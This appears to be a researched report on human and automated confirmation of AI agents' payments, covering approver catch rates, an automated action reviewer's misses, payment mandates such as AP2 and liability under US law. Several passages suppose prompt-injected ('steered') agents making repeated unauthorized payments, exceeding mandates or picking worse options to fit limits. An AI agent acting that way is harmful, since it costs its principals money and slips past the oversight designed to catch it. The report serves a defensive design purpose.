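The simplest way to save attention is to ask less often. If the approver's time costs €30 an hour, 6.9 hours cost about €208. Assuming small payments are bad as often as large ones, checking a payment is worthwhile only if a mistake would lose more than €208. At the 13.6% catch rate, the break-even amount rises to about €613.

If bad payments tend to be large, checking only payments above a threshold also means that more of the payments checked are bad. Suppose the firm checks the largest 50 of every 500 payments, and half of the bad ones are among them. The approver then sees one bad payment in every 100 checked and needs 1.4 hours to stop one.

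But the firm would stop only 20% of all bad payments, compared with 40% before. To stop as many as before, the approver would have to catch 80% of the bad payments above the threshold. The firm might still lose less money than those percentages suggest, because it would skip only the smaller payments.

In Anthropic's study, testers did better early in a session, which gives some support for sending fewer requests. But even early in a session they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, which suggests that a threshold isn't enough by itself.

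### Fewer but fuller requests

A firm can also combine several payments into one request that gives the approver more information. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for a whole task before it starts. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may well pay more attention to a plan.

The 39% doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous steps, however, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design. A plan also appears when the user expects to make a decision. The comparison would be more useful if researchers put a dangerous step into some plans and counted how many people noticed it.

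Whether batching payments saves attention depends on how it changes the catch rate. Suppose the approver spends two minutes on a batch of 20 invoices, instead of 20 seconds on each invoice, and one batch in 25 contains a bad payment. If the approver still catches 40% of bad payments, stopping one takes about 2.1 hours. Batching takes less time per stopped payment as long as the catch rate stays above 12%, but at 12% the firm would stop far fewer bad payments than it did when the approver checked each invoice individually.

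Batches probably work best when the invoices are similar enough for an odd one to stand out. An approver who sees twelve monthly payments to the same supplier can notice that one is ten times as large as the others, which an individual request wouldn't show. In a batch of unrelated invoices, the bad one may be harder to find. The approver also needs to be able to refuse one payment without rejecting the whole batch. Otherwise they will be under pressure to approve a doubtful invoice along with the urgent ones.

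### Adding a second approver

If two people both have to approve and each independently catches 40% of the bad payments, together they catch 64% (1 − 0.60²). The second person catches an extra 24% of the bad payments but has to check nearly all 500, so each additional bad payment they stop takes about 11.6 hours, compared with 6.9 for the first approver.

A second approver helps less if either person relies on the other. If both become less careful and each catches only 25%, together they catch about 44%, slightly more than the 40% that one careful approver catches alone. If each catches less than about 22.5%, the single careful approver catches more. Showing the second person that the first has already approved probably increases this reliance, so the system should hide the first decision until both have answered.

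Software can also serve as the second reviewer. Claude Code's auto mode has a language model review actions and block the ones it considers dangerous. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands that the testers saw. The testers blocked only six of the 116 it missed. At a catch rate of 13.6%, they would have blocked about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the software's. The commands the software missed were apparently hard for people to catch as well, so adding a person raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

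The software does worse on real cases than on planted ones. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A payment reviewer could misread "sort out the supplier's invoice" in the same way.

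Anthropic gives this reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also leaves out the web pages and files the agent has read, because an attacker might have hidden instructions in them. Including this material made the reviewer less accurate in Anthropic's tests. A payment firm could try the same with its human approvers by showing them the payment details first and the agent's reasons only on request.

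Automated review may be more useful for choosing which payments people should check. In the same tests, the software wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If it performed equally well on payments, it would flag about two good payments in every 500, along with 83% of the bad ones. The approver would then examine about three payments instead of 500 and could spend ten minutes on each. If the extra time raised the approver's catch rate to 90% of the flagged bad payments, the firm would stop 75% of all its bad payments, with about 38 minutes of review for each one stopped.

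These figures come from coding, and a payment system could do much worse. A false invoice can look ordinary to software that has only the payee, the amount and the user's instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, so a firm that adopts automated review for small payments has good reason to keep human confirmation for the largest ones.

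## Permission signed in advance: payment mandates and who bears the loss

A firm that confirms every payment loses much of the benefit of using an agent. Payment companies are therefore building systems in which a customer signs limits in advance, called a mandate, and the agent buys within them unsupervised. The most detailed public design for mandates is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, whose working groups will continue developing it.

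### Two mandates, open or closed

The current specification, Agent Payments Protocol's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, splits the customer's permission into two documents. The merchant receives a checkout mandate covering the goods, and the companies that handle the money receive a payment mandate covering the payment. These companies include the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which gives the agent a payment token.

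Both mandates can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a future purchase, and a closed one describes a single purchase exactly.

| Mandate | What it can contain when open | What it contains when closed | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants | The cart, signed by the merchant | The merchant |
| Payment | Payees, payment methods, amount range, dates, frequency and total budget | Payee, amount, payment method and a digest of the cart | The credential provider, the merchant's payment processor and, where one is involved, the card network |

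The digest ties the payment to one cart, so a thief can't use a stolen payment mandate for a different cart. An open mandate also contains the agent's public key, so no one can use it without the matching private key.

The agent drafts the mandate, and the customer reads and approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model. The trusted surface could be a separate wallet app or a non-AI part of the shopping app. A wallet on a separate phone is much closer to an out-of-band channel than a window in the agent's own app. AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent hold the signing key, but then merchants have to trust that company to keep the key away from the agent.

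AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Its safety therefore depends on the companies that check the mandates.

### The same shoes, with and without the customer

The documentation of the Agent Payments Protocol includes an example in which an agent buys limited-edition gold sneakers for $199. If the customer is present, the purchase works like this:

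1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs it.
2. The trusted surface shows the customer the cart and the payment. The customer approves, which signs both closed mandates.
3. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token for this purchase.
4. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with its cart, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase before taking the money.

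If the customer won't be present, they sign two open mandates first. In the example, these allow one pair of those sneakers, from one named merchant, for at most $200, and expire after an hour. The agent later gets a signed cart and signs the closed mandates with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider receive the customer's limits along with details of the agent's purchase. The price, shoes and merchant all meet the limits, so the payment goes through.

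The customer who was present saw the actual cart, which included 30-day returns. The absent customer approved only the limits, and the current specification defines no standard limit for return policies, so the same shoes sold without returns would also satisfy the mandate. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an article on the original version by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, listed refundability among the things a customer could specify. Developers can still add a limit on return policies as an extension.

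### Calling the customer back

A merchant or credential provider that can't tell whether a purchase meets the limits can return an "unresolved_constraint" error. The customer then has to approve the exact purchase, as if they had been present from the start. A request for "comfortable white running shoes" might need this approval, because the merchant can't match it to a specific product.

AP2 fails closed when the mandate contains a type of limit that the checking software doesn't recognize, because the software must treat that limit as unmet. For example, a new rule about returns would block a purchase at a merchant running older software instead of being ignored.

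A card issuer can also challenge a payment through 3-D Secure, the card industry's system for asking cardholders to confirm online purchases. The customer must answer on a trusted surface, such as the bank's app.

Going back to the customer for confirmation is mostly optional, and a merchant has little reason to question a sale it wants to make. The customer's bank or wallet provider is better placed to require it. AP2 doesn't specify how to reach an absent customer or how long to wait for an answer. A bank could use CIBA for this, and the purchase would lapse if the customer didn't answer.

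### Few agents buy alone so far

Sources disagree about how common unattended purchases are. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, another law firm's analysis, describes agents as already booking flights, renewing subscriptions and buying gifts without a human reviewing the specific transaction. According to the Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors*, shopping agents don't yet act fully autonomously, and the cardholder still approves the payment.

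The evidence on card purchases mostly supports the Nilson Report. AP2's documentation places delegated purchases in "the near future", and its sample programs use simulated payment companies. The August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard that connects shopping agents with merchants, includes AP2 as an extension that works only if both sides support it. In March 2026, OpenAI began shutting down Instant Checkout, a ChatGPT shopping feature that had attracted few users, according to The Daily Upside's *Why American Express Doesn’t Fear an Agentic AI Shop-ocalypse*.

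Goodwin gives no figures, and some agents do make payments on their own, as the two crypto wallets did. But there is very little experience of how mandates perform when customers are absent and attackers try to misuse them.

### What the card companies require

American Express published its own design, Intent Intelligence, on 13 October 2026. According to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, the customer approves instructions such as the merchant and maximum budget. The system turns them into an identifier and a token, which the agent exchanges for a payment credential limited to those instructions. The card issuer therefore knows what the customer wanted before the agent buys anything.

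The instructions can be fairly detailed. In an example from etailment's *American Express* (2026), the agent may buy travel insurance only after it has booked the flights. In Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026), an American Express executive describes a customer who asks for white Nike shoes in size 9 and an agent that mistakenly orders from Adidas. The system would block that purchase.

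A purchase from the wrong merchant is relatively easy to catch, because a card payment identifies the merchant. To catch an item in the wrong colour, the issuer would need to see the cart, and American Express was still developing its specification for cart details when it released the developer kit in April. No company was using Intent Intelligence in a live service by October, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked for* (2026).

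American Express also plans to cover charges caused by agents' errors. Under the terms in the company's *The next generation of commerce*, the agent must be registered, American Express must have received the customer's authenticated instructions, and the customer must first try to return the goods. The company may reject claims based on subjective words such as "best" or "really nice".

Even a clear budget may leave most of the choice to the agent. Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, gives the example of an agent that fills a cart with ten items for a three-year-old's unicorn party (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). A bank can check the total, but it can't easily judge whether each item suits the party.

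According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register with it, authenticate the customer's instruction, enforce controls that match that instruction and keep records of each transaction. The duties Goodwin lists don't include confirming every payment. Goodwin says Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance, but doesn't give specific duties for it. Goodwin recommends pausing for confirmation when the merchant or amount is unusual or the agent uses a new payment method.

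### A record that doesn't stop the payment

The Legal Context Protocol, launched in June 2026, covers the merchant's side of the agreement. The seller publishes its terms, and the agent compares them with a published digest. The payment record includes that digest, so either side can later prove which terms applied.

The American Arbitration Association, which manages the Legal Context Protocol with the company Integra Ledger, writes in *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* that the protocol is "not a checkpoint in the transaction" and doesn't block payments. In the protocol's worked example, the agent's policy software reads the terms and permits the purchase. PYMNTS therefore appears to be wrong in reporting that the protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

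A firm could program that software to hold any purchase with a no-refund clause until somebody confirms it. The safeguard would then come from the firm's rule, because the protocol on its own would help only in the later dispute.

### Is a mandate just an earlier confirmation?

A payment mandate signed in advance is, in several ways, an out-of-band confirmation that fails closed. The customer signs it outside the agent, and no payment goes through without a valid signature. The customer may also judge it more carefully, because they can read one mandate at a quiet moment instead of answering dozens of prompts.

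But the customer approves a whole range of payments before knowing which one the agent will make. Suppose the firm signs a mandate that allows the agent to pay its supplier's invoices of up to €5,000 for three months. The €4,800 invoice from the first section, for goods that never arrived, would meet every limit, but an approver who had to confirm it might remember that the warehouse was still waiting for the goods.

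For some payments, nothing important can change between signing and paying. A firm that has signed a one-year lease already knows the landlord, the rent and the due dates, so it loses very little by approving the payments in advance. When it orders goods from a supplier, it can't yet know whether they will arrive or whether the invoice will be correct. A mandate also becomes stale as it ages, which is a good reason for AP2's recommendation that it expire as soon as the task allows.

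### Limits that have to add up

If a mandate allows €500 per payment but sets no total, a steered agent that makes 100 payments overnight can spend €50,000. A cumulative budget of €2,000 would stop it after the fourth payment.

| Limit | Must it be cumulative? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Yes | A bank or wallet that sees every payment |
| Number of payments | Yes | The same bank or wallet |
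| Quantity of goods | Yes, if the agent can order more than once | A merchant for its own orders, or a shared record for several merchants |
| Permitted payees | No | The bank or wallet |
| Expiry date | No | Anyone who checks the mandate |

AP2 has a cumulative budget for repeated payments. Under the specification, an agent is not supposed to reuse a single-use mandate unless the first attempt fails. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping uses, but the specification doesn't require them to. If none of them rejected the repeats, a steered agent could buy the $199 shoes ten times within the hour, spending $1,990 under a $200 mandate.

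AP2 suggests putting the agent's key behind ordinary code that refuses a second signature. That works if the steered agent can't reach the key. It would be safer for the credential provider to mark the mandate as used, as with the single-use authority Das proposes.

The enforcer also has to reserve the money when it checks the budget. Otherwise, two €1,500 payments that arrive together could both pass a €2,000 limit, because neither has been counted against it yet. If the limit resets each calendar month, an agent could also spend €2,000 just before midnight on the last day and another €2,000 just after. A limit on spending in any 30-day period avoids this. The account needs an overall limit as well, because five mandates of €2,000 each would together allow €10,000.

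AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in cents, but its example of a $1,000 budget uses the figure 1000.00. A developer who assumed both were in cents would write that budget as 100000, which a bank might read as $100,000. The trusted surface should therefore show the customer the amount the bank will enforce.

### At the edge of the mandate

Suppose the shoes now cost $203. The merchant and credential provider should reject the purchase, and the agent can then ask the customer to approve that exact cart. This is better than asking for a higher limit, because a customer who raised the limit to $250 would also let the agent pay $250 for the shoes.

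An agent can also stay within a spending limit by choosing something worse. With a €300 limit on a flight, it might buy a nonrefundable ticket for €295 because the refundable one costs €310. The customer would probably have paid the extra €15 but is never asked. PYMNTS similarly notes that an agent with a $3,000 holiday budget could choose a nonrefundable fare, add insurance and split the trip across several charges.

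Customers also need a way to end a mandate early. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent let them manage active mandates, but its specification doesn't cover managing them through a separate wallet. A steered agent might keep using a mandate that the customer thinks they have cancelled. Cancelling it at the bank would be more reliable, and American Express plans to let customers manage their purchase instructions in its own app.

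### Limits alone, or confirmation each time

The argument for relying on limits alone is that they are consistent. A bank enforces a €2,000 budget just as well on the thousandth payment as on the first, and at any hour, while people who check payments may miss most of the bad ones.

A calculation supports part of this. Suppose a steered agent requests €2,000 payments one after another, and the firm shuts it down at the first refusal. If the approver refuses each bad request with probability p, an average of (1 − p)/p requests get through first. The table compares the resulting payments with a €2,000 budget, using the catch rates from the previous section as p.

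| Catch rate | Average loss with confirmation alone | Loss with the budget alone | Average loss with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | €500 | €2,000 | €400 |
| 40% | €3,000 | €2,000 | €1,200 |
| 13.6% | about €12,700 | €2,000 | about €1,730 |

Confirmation alone does better than the budget only if the approver catches more than half of the bad requests. The comparison also favors confirmation, because without a budget the agent could request €20,000 instead.

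A budget limits a theft but doesn't help anyone notice it. A steered agent could take €2,000 every month until somebody checked the accounts, whereas one refused confirmation would alert the firm immediately. The budget must also be large enough to cover the firm's normal payments. If the firm pays suppliers €200,000 a month, a limit at that level could still allow a disastrous loss.

For some payments, only a person can know whether the goods arrived or whether anyone still wants them. Supporters of confirming each payment rely on this argument, but a person can't investigate hundreds of payments properly, and the firm may already have records that software can check. Matching invoices with delivery receipts would catch missing goods without using the approver's attention.

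A firm can decide whether a mandate is enough by imagining the worst payment it allows. If the firm could tolerate making that payment repeatedly until the budget ran out, it doesn't need confirmation. If not, it should narrow the mandate or require confirmation. By this test, a €20 subscription needs only a mandate, while the €4,800 invoice needs confirmation unless the firm can check the delivery some other way. The cumulative limit should still apply to confirmed payments, because it protects the firm when the approver makes a mistake.

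### Who bears the loss in the United States

US law has different rules for different kinds of payment. Goodwin considers the division of losses between customers and their banks largely settled, although none of the rules it describes was written for AI agents.

| Rule | What it covers | What it provides, according to Goodwin |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation E | Electronic transfers from consumers' accounts | If a consumer gives an agent their credentials, the law presumes that its transfers are authorized, even outside its instructions |
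| Regulation Z | Consumer credit cards | A payment is authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority |
| Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | Businesses' payment orders and all wire transfers | An order binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

Under Regulation E, a customer whose agent misuses the banking password therefore has a weak claim against the bank. This changes once the customer tells the bank that the agent's authority has ended, so proof of that notice could decide who pays. Goodwin doesn't discuss the harder case of an agent steered by an attacker, where the customer gave the agent the credentials but the attacker chose the payment.

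Under Regulation Z, someone has apparent authority if they reasonably appear to have permission. Goodwin thinks this "arguably" covers an agent that exceeds its instructions, but that is a lawyer's opinion, not settled law. Cardholders can still dispute goods they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss. A signed checkout mandate would help the merchant show what the customer agreed to buy.

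Article 4A most clearly links confirmation to who bears the loss. Suppose a US firm and its bank agree that the bank will telephone an approver about any payment over $1,000, and a steered agent orders one for $4,800. If the approver wrongly says yes, the order binds the firm, provided the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank acted in good faith. If the bank pays without calling, it hasn't followed the procedure and will probably bear the loss. A record of the call, or the lack of one, could settle who is liable.

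The result may be different if the firm builds its own confirmation step but leaves it out of its agreement with the bank. If that step fails, the bank can still say it followed the agreed procedure, which might have required only the agent's valid credential. A firm that relies on confirmation should therefore try to write it into the agreement, including what happens when nobody answers a confirmation request.

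The law is least settled on disputes between customers and the companies that provide their agents. Goodwin expects courts to decide these case by case, under general legal principles, by looking at what the customer said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Lawyers writing for Mondaq likewise expect disputes to depend on proof of what the customer authorized. Complying with a card network's rules may protect a provider from the network's fines, but it doesn't prevent customers from suing.

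In one of Goodwin's examples, an agent books a flight that meets all the customer's instructions but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and check the bags in again. The customer could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, even though nobody wrote it down. A mandate wouldn't settle this, because it would show only the price, dates and destination that the customer had approved. If the customer had seen the one-hour connection and confirmed the booking, they would find it much harder to call the payment unauthorized.
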